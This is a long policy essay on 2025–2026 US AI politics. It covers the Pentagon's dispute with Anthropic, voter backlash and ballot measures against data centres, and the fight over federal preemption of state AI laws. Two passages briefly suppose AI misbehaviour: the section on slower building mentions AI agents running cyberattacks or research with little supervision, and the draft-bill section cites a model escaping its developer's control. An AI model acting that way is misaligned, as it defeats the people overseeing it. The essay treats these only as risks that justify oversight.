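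Google's employees had used this kind of pressure in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract expire. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers. The military's current Maven software comes from the data company Palantir and is one of the systems in which ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude.

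Voters played little part in these events. OpenAI faced a backlash from its workers and customers, who can hurt a company within days. The Pentagon has no customers to lose, and there is little sign that anyone in the administration worried about losing votes. Trump and Hegseth instead seem to have expected a public fight with Anthropic to help them, and their language grew harsher as the coverage increased.

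Public attention may have made a settlement harder for Anthropic to reach. Lin described the government as pursuing both a private negotiation that was close to success and a public campaign to punish the company. She thought it plausible that officials "would have quietly made a deal" once they had made an example of Anthropic. But if Anthropic had been quieter, it might have faced the same ultimatum with less support. The Pentagon had already demanded the removal of the limits when the press took an interest.

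The government's dependence on Anthropic's technology did not save the contract either, although it left room for other work with the government. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. Relations with the rest of the government stayed uneven, and in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon is less vulnerable if one of them refuses its terms.

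The amendment addresses the risk of domestic surveillance, so any gain is in social protection. Anthropic had objected that the technology for autonomous weapons is not yet safe enough, but OpenAI's contract still defers to law and Pentagon policy on them. The military also lost the older agreement, which had ruled out lethal autonomous warfare whatever the law allowed. Michael told the reporters in September that the move away from Anthropic had "been great".

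## Data centre agreements and the 2026 ballot measures

Voters had little to do with the Pentagon dispute, but they have played a large part in restricting data centres. These are warehouses full of servers, and the largest ones planned for AI would use more electricity than a big city. For years, companies arranged them with county boards, state development agencies and electric utilities, and few residents knew about the talks. Then, on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states approved 43 of 44 measures restricting data centres, with average support of 75%, according to *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026).

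### How companies and counties make a deal

A company looking for a site often starts by asking local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It may also hide its involvement by having a developer or a new shell company buy the land and apply for permits, while the project goes by a code name. The Associated Press reporters Levy and Huamani (2026) write in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* that people nearby may know little or nothing until the project appears on a municipal board's agenda. In Boyce, Louisiana, for instance, such agreements hid a technology company's talks with several local and state officials, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*.

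Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. They told Tom's Hardware (*Many talks between data center developers and local governments*) that they want to avoid breaking insider trading rules, since news of a large investment can move a company's share price. Landowners would also ask for higher prices if they knew the buyer was Google. But these reasons apply mainly to the buyer's name and the purchase of the land. Officials could often disclose how much water a project needs, or how much tax they plan to forgive, without naming anyone.

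The tax break usually has two parts. A county may reduce the property tax on the site for years, and nearly 40 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. The sales tax exemption can be worth more because the chips are so expensive. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal estimated that graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, make up about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data centre. The senators spent a year investigating seven data centre companies and published their findings in October 2026. Popli (2026) reported on the findings for TIME in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*, and InternetUA summarised them in detail in *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026).

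Sales tax exemptions attract little attention because state law often grants them to any project that qualifies, so no local board has to vote on them, and because no one gets a bill for the tax a state doesn't collect. The few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents per dollar of exemption, according to the AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*.

The company also needs a contract with the local utility. A state commission usually must approve the utility's rates and new power stations, in technical proceedings that few residents follow. If the utility builds plants or power lines for a data centre, it can normally recover the cost from all its customers over several decades. The contract therefore helps determine how much households pay, and what happens if the company leaves early. The companies did not answer the three senators' questions about these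 contracts and their rates, according to Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026).

Residents often first hear about a project when the council holds a zoning vote, which might rezone farmland for industrial use. By then, officials may have been negotiating for months and have come to see the project as their own. They also depend on the company for most of what they know about it. Liu (2026) argues in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* that underfunded local governments are no match for the developers. A county that asks for more also risks losing the project to one that asks for less, which gives the company structural power even before it makes a threat.

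### Richland Parish and Port Washington

In December 2024, residents of Richland Parish, in rural north-eastern Louisiana, learned that Meta would build a data centre there when the company announced a $10 billion project with about 500 permanent jobs. Louisiana's legislature had created a sales tax break for data centres earlier that year. The plan has since grown to $50 billion and 4,500 megawatts, roughly four times the peak demand of New Orleans.

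If processors account for 39% of the $50 billion, Meta will buy $19.5 billion worth, and Louisiana will forgo almost $1 billion by exempting them from its 5% state sales tax. This rough estimate is probably too low, because equipping a gigawatt of AI computing usually costs tens of billions of dollars, and Meta will have to replace the chips as they age.

Households may also pay through their electricity bills. The utility, Entergy, wants to buy a power station in the parish, and analysts think Meta's project is the main reason. InternetUA reports that the purchase could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible for the cost.

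The project has benefited some local people, including teachers, who received bonuses of $50,000 after construction began, according to Curi. Entergy's customers elsewhere would help pay for the power station without any comparable benefit, but few people will organise a campaign over $10 a month, especially when they can't easily tell what caused it. This helps keep public attention off a deal even after the company has announced it.

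OpenAI and the software company Oracle are behind a $15 billion data centre in Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee. The city offered help through a tax increment district, which uses the extra property tax from a new development to pay for roads, pipes and other works that serve it. A local group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected about 1,000 signatures for an ordinance on such districts, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). The ordinance would require the city to get voters' approval for any district with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more.

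The ordinance passed on 7 April 2026 by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). It gave residents power over future deals, but Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that it came too late to affect the OpenAI project that had angered them.

### How opposition grew

In March 2025, the research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects, a figure cited by Blumenthal (2026) in *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions*. The total includes delayed projects, so it overstates how much the protesters stopped. National politicians were slower to react. As late as December 2025, Fortune (2025) described American voters as "starting to voice some doubts" about AI.

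JB Pritzker of Illinois, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, all governors with presidential ambitions, had offered developers generous tax breaks but were retreating a few months later, by February 2026, according to Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026). But Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium. Opponents in several states then turned to ballot measures, the policy tracking firm MultiState noted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national moratorium. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). At least one project there was almost ready to build.

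Polls found similar levels of opposition in May and November. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll in November said they would oppose a data centre in their community, compared with seven in ten adults in Gallup's May survey. The two polls asked different groups of people, so the higher figure does not show that opposition grew, but people did become more willing to act on their opinion.

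The best-documented objection to data centres is that they raise electricity bills. In the power market that covers 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, the annual cost of paying power stations to be available at peak demand rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year. TechRepublic's *Elizabeth Warren, Other Senators Probe Whether AI Data Centers Are Driving Up* attributes $9.3 billion of the new total to data centres. TechRepublic also links data centres to electricity price increases of 12% in Ohio and about 20% in New Jersey, though fuel prices and ageing grids affect bills too.

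Neighbours complain about noise, dirty air and the effect on their water, and some fear more surveillance, as the campaign group Free Press describes in *Local Communities Unite to Stop the Growth of Data Centers*. Secrecy makes these worries worse. Anita Verma-Lallian, who develops data centres in Arizona, told Levy and Huamani that hiding a company's involvement "raises people’s suspicion". Some also resent the companies' tax breaks as unfair. Drew Nations, a developer in North Carolina, imagined a resident asking why a trillion-dollar company gets a tax break "and I don’t".

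It is much harder to say how many people oppose data centres because they dislike AI or the companies that make it. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right, but the polls and ballot results can't show it, because people worried about their well water and people worried about superintelligence vote the same way on a zoning question. The companies' offers may help separate the two groups. If money and better electricity contracts win many people over, costs were the main problem.

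### What people voted for in November

The 43-to-1 result is one of several counts. The elections website Ballotpedia counted 41 measures on 3 November, and voters chose tighter limits in 40 of them. Its count rises to 46 of 47 when six votes from earlier in the year are included. All 41 November measures were local, and 21 were in Ohio.

EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026) reports that 28 of the measures would have limited development and 13 would have made it easier. So in many places opponents of data centres won by voting no, for example on whether to uphold a council's decision to rezone land. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, but some of the other votes were advisory, so officials may ignore the result.

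The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects, including data centres. The review would have been milder than a ban and would have covered other industries too, so the vote is weak evidence of whether people in Harwood want a data centre.

Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts. This probably matters more to officials elsewhere than any single ballot measure, because they too could lose office over a quiet deal.

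In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data centre construction. Her promised moratorium on data centres would last until legislators had dealt with property rights, air, water and the power supply, which they could do in a session that finishes in the middle of 2027. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Abbott himself had ordered the Texas environmental regulator to issue no more permits for data centres. He had governed during the boom, so his late reversal is good evidence that he feared the voters. It resembles the Republican senators' sudden retreat over Dodd-Frank.

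Sites under construction in Texas include Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt project intended mostly for Anthropic. Nationally, Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres, according to Stanciuc. Curi cites analysts who think about 60% of the capacity planned for 2028 is at risk of delay. Both figures are estimates of risk, and much of that capacity could still open on time.

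### A vote against Trump or against data centres

The industry can take some comfort from the possibility that voters were punishing President Trump, who supported data centres and whose party lost badly across the country, rather than the technology. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, compared the industry's position to American politics before the 1996 election, which came soon after a Republican rout of the Democrats. "A lot happens in two years," he told Curi.

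This reading has some support in the candidate elections. Democrats who opposed the build-out won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but Democrats did well in most places, and voters consistently named the cost of living as their main concern. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to pick a single issue, data centres did not reach the top three, although 56% of respondents in the NBC exit poll said that data centres and AI had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate for Congress.

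Support for limits in the ballot measures, however, averaged 75%, far more than Democrats could expect in most of these towns, so many Republicans must have voted for them. The exit poll also suggests that opposition extended beyond Democrats. Even if Democrats had won 55% of the vote and all their voters had opposed a local data centre, nearly half of everyone else would still have had to oppose one for the total to reach 76%. Port Washington and Monterey Park also voted months before the midterms.

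Republican politicians didn't treat the issue as an attack on Trump either. In August, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm told technology companies to "fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy". After the election, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, credited the Democrats' gains partly to candidates who had raised questions about AI, according to EconoTimes. Not all Democrats oppose data centres. The party runs Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, and unions are among the strongest supporters of construction.

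Ballot measures also explain how an issue with low national salience could produce such lopsided results. In a race for Congress, a voter who dislikes data centres but cares more about prices will choose a candidate on prices. A ballot measure covers only data centres, so the same voter will decide on that issue even if it matters less to them. Low salience therefore protects companies less where campaigners can gather enough signatures to put the issue on the ballot.

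### Pledges and binding terms

Companies began making concessions well before November. In January 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published letters in which technology companies promised to pay their "fair share" of electricity costs. By late October, Amazon and Meta had each promised $1 billion for the communities that host their data centres, and Google said its local investments would reach the same amount by the end of 2027. Microsoft gave up a couple of local tax breaks, and Google promised to pay full property tax on all its new campuses.

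Two days after the election, OpenAI presented a "National Community Compact" and a "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint" in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. "Compute campus" is the company's new name for a data centre. The compact contains OpenAI's own promises, while the blueprint proposes rules for governments to adopt. Among other things, the company says it will pay for the power and infrastructure its campuses need, publish their water and electricity use, and commission independent noise studies. It also promises to provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers don't pay if it cancels or shrinks a project.

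| Subject | Pledges by companies | Terms that others can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI say they do not require officials to sign non-disclosure agreements | A ban in Pennsylvania |
| Electricity | OpenAI will cover costs at future campuses that it owns and operates | Special rates for very large users in some states |
| Tax | Google will pay full property tax on new campuses | Voter approval of large tax districts in Port Washington |
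| Local benefits | Funds of about $1 billion each from Amazon, Meta and Google | Payments that a signed community agreement requires |
| Construction | OpenAI will involve residents in planning | Bans in Edgewater and Monterey Park, and the permit halt in Texas |

The Senate investigation is a useful check on the pledges. Google wrote in its letter to the senators that it covers the cost of new grid infrastructure required by its growth, so that local residents do not have to. Yet the senators reported in October that none of the seven companies accepted the principle of paying for everything that would not be needed without its data centres. The companies offered to cover the direct costs of serving their sites but argued that new power stations and lines may also benefit other customers. That is sometimes true, but it leaves a lot of room for dispute over who pays for a plant like the one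 in Richland Parish.

Reports conflict on whether technology companies still use non-disclosure agreements with officials. Levy and Huamani report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google said they had stopped requiring officials to sign them, while Meta was reviewing its practice. But InternetUA reports that Google, like Meta, refused to give the senators such a commitment for local governments. Perhaps Google changed its policy after replying, or no longer requires the agreements but still uses them when officials are willing. The title of Warren's press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, says the companies "Will Continue Using NDAs and Seeking Tax Breaks".

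OpenAI's promise has gaps too. It exempts "competitively sensitive information", which a company could stretch to cover most of what residents want to know, and the compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. The blueprint is more ambitious and proposes that governments make large electricity users pay for the grid costs they create and publish tax agreements, with "clawback" clauses to recover the money if a company breaks its commitments. These rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which may be part of their appeal to OpenAI.

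Amazon, Meta and Google have promised about $3 billion in new funds over several years, half a percent of the more than $600 billion that they and Microsoft expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. The money can still be significant for a single county. OpenAI says it has committed $80 million to Effingham County, Georgia, including free school meals for all 14,000 students. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group against a data centre in rural Pennsylvania, called Amazon's commitments "propaganda".

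Congress has produced few binding rules. In September, the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The act would only require states to consider making large users pay the extra costs they cause, but it failed a procedural vote in the Senate. Representative Jamie Raskin wrote to four companies that month about their secret agreements, according to Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026) mentions a bipartisan House bill on the subject and Pennsylvania's ban.

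Public attention clearly came before these changes, and the industry says it caused them. Balaji Tammabattula, chief operating officer of the developer BaRupOn, said the midterms had helped developers see how much they need local support, because "it’s impossible to build without them". The terms also moved away from what both companies and officials had wanted, most obviously where voters banned projects or removed the people who had approved them. The strongest changes are binding, and a ban in a city charter should last longer than an ordinary ordinance, which a council can often repeal alone. The companies' concessions are mostly pledges, and many came before the November vote, which suggests the companies hoped to soften the result.

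### Does slower building reduce the risk from AI models?

Nearly all of these gains are in social protection: lower bills, less noise, more open government and a better share of the money. But the restrictions could also affect frontier safety, because developers need enormous numbers of chips to train and run the most capable models.

If new data centres open late, developers will have less computing power for training runs and experiments than they planned. That could slow the growth of dangerous abilities, giving researchers more time to learn how to test and control the models and governments more time to write rules. Developers would also be able to run fewer copies of a model at once, which matters if the worry is that large numbers of AI agents could carry out cyberattacks or do AI research with little supervision.

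The benefit may not be large, for several reasons. Developers can build in other states or abroad, possibly in places with weaker security or less oversight. They can also get more out of their existing chips by improving their methods. When computing power is scarce, a company may protect its most ambitious training runs and cut back on cheap services for the public, or on safety research, which also needs chips. The capacity at risk is mostly for 2028, so the restrictions will have little effect on the models that developers are training now. Chips that pile up during a moratorium could also cause a sudden jump in computing power when it ends.

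Local restrictions also delay companies based on where they build, regardless of how careful they are. A long halt in Texas could hold up a site meant mostly for Anthropic while a less cautious competitor carries on building in another state. If the delays fell mainly on American companies, Chinese developers would catch up somewhat, and American companies might respond by testing less. However, a company with a large lead would not necessarily use it to be careful.

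On balance, a broad and lasting slowdown would probably reduce the risk a little, mainly by providing time. The patchwork of 2026 is less likely to reduce it, because companies have more ways around it, and some of those could increase the risk. Much also depends on what governments do with the delay. Hinojosa's moratorium would end once Texas has new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the state could pass all of those laws without learning anything about the AI models.

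Control over construction gives states bargaining power. A governor could, for instance, refuse permits to a developer that won't allow independent safety tests, and the developer would have a strong reason to agree if other states were also restricting data centres. So far the new officials have made other demands, which Curi lists as company-funded power and infrastructure, an end to tax breaks and secret deals, and protection for workers and the environment.

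## The fight over overriding state AI laws

A governor can make demands of AI developers only while federal law allows it. Under the US Constitution, a federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often sets a national minimum and lets states go further. It can also forbid states to go further, or bar them from regulating a subject at all, even if it passes no federal rules in place of theirs. In 2025 much of the AI industry backed a ban on state AI regulation with no federal rules to replace it. After that failed, the debate shifted to what the companies would accept in exchange for a narrower ban.

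### Why companies want one set of rules

In the first months of 2025, legislators in 45 states considered nearly 600 AI bills, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Insurance Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google argued that state rules would hold the technology back, and that Meta told the White House such rules would raise compliance costs. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Supporters of overriding state laws also worried that these laws would help China catch up.

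The companies have a point about the number of bills. A firm that sells hiring software, for example, could face a different definition of an automated decision in every state. But many other industries already cope with varying state and local rules, as Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, noted in Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Congress had also passed very few AI rules, so a ban on state regulation would have left most uses of AI without specific regulation.

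For frontier safety, the most important laws at stake are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and penalises them if they break the commitments in those frameworks. The RAISE Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores, has similar requirements. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill exempts smaller companies and would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Developers who fight such laws are therefore probably more worried about what states will pass next than about the cost of complying.

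### The ten-year moratorium

Late on a Sunday night in May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of President Trump's budget bill. One clause said that for ten years no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The clause was deep inside the bill, and most reporters were writing about the proposed cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, as Branch and Beller complained that week in *Buried in Congress’s Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight* (2025).

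The committee approved the bill within days, and the House passed it on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for it and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that most of the opposition formed only after the House vote. Until then, this was an almost pure case of quiet politics. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the companies had offered nothing in return, and the clause got further than many of its supporters expected.

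Senate procedure then gave opponents time and an extra argument. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars such bills from including provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a funding condition. States would have to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funding, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this, but some Republicans now had to explain why their states might lose popular internet grants.

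The opponents had little in common apart from disliking the clause. Forty state attorneys general, legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors objected, mostly because it would take away their power to protect their residents. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was angry because her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years. Unions, civil rights groups and faith groups also opposed it. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and told listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies.

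Some opponents were thinking about more capable future AI. Greene wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. In a *New York Times* essay on 5 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for federal transparency rules instead of the moratorium, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. But frontier safety was a minor theme compared with children and states' rights.

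Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the key vote. She had negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and spared some state laws, including those on child safety, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a letter, 130 organisations warned that this wording could still override the child safety laws, and IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that the letter changed Blackburn's mind. Cruz would not remove the words, so Blackburn abandoned the deal. In a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the clause could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By creators she meant people such as musicians, an important constituency in Nashville.

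Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz had urged colleagues to strip the clause once he knew he would lose. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove it, only four Republicans needed to join them. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn became the fourth.

President Trump never said anything specific about the clause, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). His silence made the revolt easier, because Republican senators could vote against the clause without defying him. Davis said he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral, while David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, pushed for the clause.

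### The defence bill and the executive order

The companies and their allies tried again in November through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it has to pass. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told Punchbowl News on 17 November that leaders were looking at adding preemption of state AI laws to the bill. Scalise was one of the plan's main backers, and he made it public himself. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the likely targets were New York and California.

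Opponents were ready this time. Within about a week, state attorneys general of both parties wrote to Congress, citing AI scams and chatbots that feed users' delusions or talk to children inappropriately. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that more than 270 state lawmakers backed them. Two prominent Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also opposed the plan. Some versions of the proposal now included a narrow set of federal standards, an early concession from the industry's side.

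On 2 December, Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" to override state AI laws. Members of the armed services committees had also resisted, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). They may have done so partly to keep an unrelated dispute out of their bill. That possibility makes the second defeat weaker evidence of public pressure than the first.

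Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed some federal agencies to help the Justice Department work around them. The technology industry praised the order, according to UBS. A draft had been circulating since November, and Bannon and Davis attacked the order much as they had attacked the moratorium, but this time their attacks made no difference. Opponents had needed four Republican senators to block the moratorium, but to stop the order they would have had to change Trump's mind, and he could not run for president again.

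An executive order is weaker than a statute. It can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or give the state a reason to drop it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

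### Offers of federal rules in 2026

By mid-2026, Congress was discussing a trade that would establish federal AI rules but take some power over AI from the states. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

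*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days earlier and that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week. Unions and consumer groups objected to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

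Because the two members had published the text, their critics could argue about its terms without first having to discover the clause. In July, the members introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws on the most capable models but left other state laws in place, including those on child safety.

In June, Anthropic also said that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). The company was already sending lawmakers ideas, and some of those ideas appeared in a bill that autumn.

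### Anthropic's confidential bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. The draft, last edited on 29 September, used thresholds of 10^25 computing operations for models and $500 million in revenue for developers, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

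The draft would have created a role for independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models for catastrophic risks. A developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model, for 45 days, according to Rijo's headline.

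The conditions for blocking were narrow. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

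In exchange, states would lose power over public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. States would keep their child safety and civil rights laws.

People who work on AI safety were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act and collected the main objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that evaluators would not need a licence, so they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from failing to block one. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.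 Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. This seems the most serious flaw, since Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly. But Hashim thought parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's rules on company security and AI systems that do AI research.

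Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within a few days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the damage thresholds came straight from California law, officials could abuse a power to halt models, and the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. He promised to reword the preemption provisions so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the bill included preemption partly because some members of Congress won't vote for AI rules unless those rules also restrict regulation somewhere.

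Anthropic had reason to fear government abuse, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it and the Commerce Department had made it withdraw its best models in June. Mowshowitz still thought the company had put its own protection ahead of the government's ability to act in an emergency, when a mistake might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

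On 7 December, Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Very few voters probably followed this dispute over evaluators and standards of proof. The critics were Bores and a fairly small group of lawyers, writers and campaigners, but their good opinion matters to a company that presents itself as the careful one. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after they complained, and it would have had little reason to do so that soon otherwise. But the promise concerned a draft that no member of Congress had introduced.

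### Who made the noise

| Attempt | How it began | What supporters offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | A clause in a very large bill | Nothing at first, then exemptions for some state laws | The Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, November to December 2025 | A late addition to a bill on another subject | Narrow federal standards, in some versions | Republican leaders dropped it |
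| Executive order, December 2025 | The president's signature | No new safety rules for developers | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | A published draft | Audits twice a year | The sponsors narrowed it |
| Anthropic's draft, autumn 2026 | A confidential text for congressional offices | Independent evaluators and a way to block models in court | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

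Preemption is a dry legal subject, but the moratorium drew public attention, partly because it was so broad. A ten-year ban on state AI laws with nothing to replace them is easy to explain on a podcast. Because the ban threatened laws on deepfakes, children, hiring and medicine, people in each of those fields had reason to oppose it. Opponents also objected to the secrecy, and members like Greene could say that their own leaders had misled them.

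Most of the documented opposition came from governors, attorneys general, state legislators and organised groups. Some of Bannon's listeners surely called their senators, but it is hard to say how many. The polls don't suggest a mass movement. A letter from members of Congress, Matsui (2025), cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. But few of them would have changed their vote over the issue.

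State officials also had their own reason to oppose preemption, which would take away their power. In Culpepper's account the organised insiders are usually businesses, but governors and attorneys general are insiders too, and they know how to reach a senator. The 2025 fight was therefore largely between two groups of insiders, one of which gained by making it public. Voters still mattered as an audience. Nearly all the officials were elected, and they talked about children rather than the division of powers because they expected voters to care about children. Senators could not know how much latent opinion there was, and four of them were unwilling to test it.

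Later drafts, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's text, took account of this by exempting state laws on child safety. That would remove the coalition's most popular argument and give parents' groups and many attorneys general less reason to fight. The lesser-known frontier safety laws would then lose many of their defenders. The public outcry in 2025 protected both kinds of law, but mainly because the moratorium had threatened both.

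### The industry's election money

Companies can respond to public attention by trying to keep politicians from encouraging it. Eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026). In August 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The industry's best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, had collected $140 million by October 2026. Anthropic funded an opposing group, Public First Action, which favours regulation.

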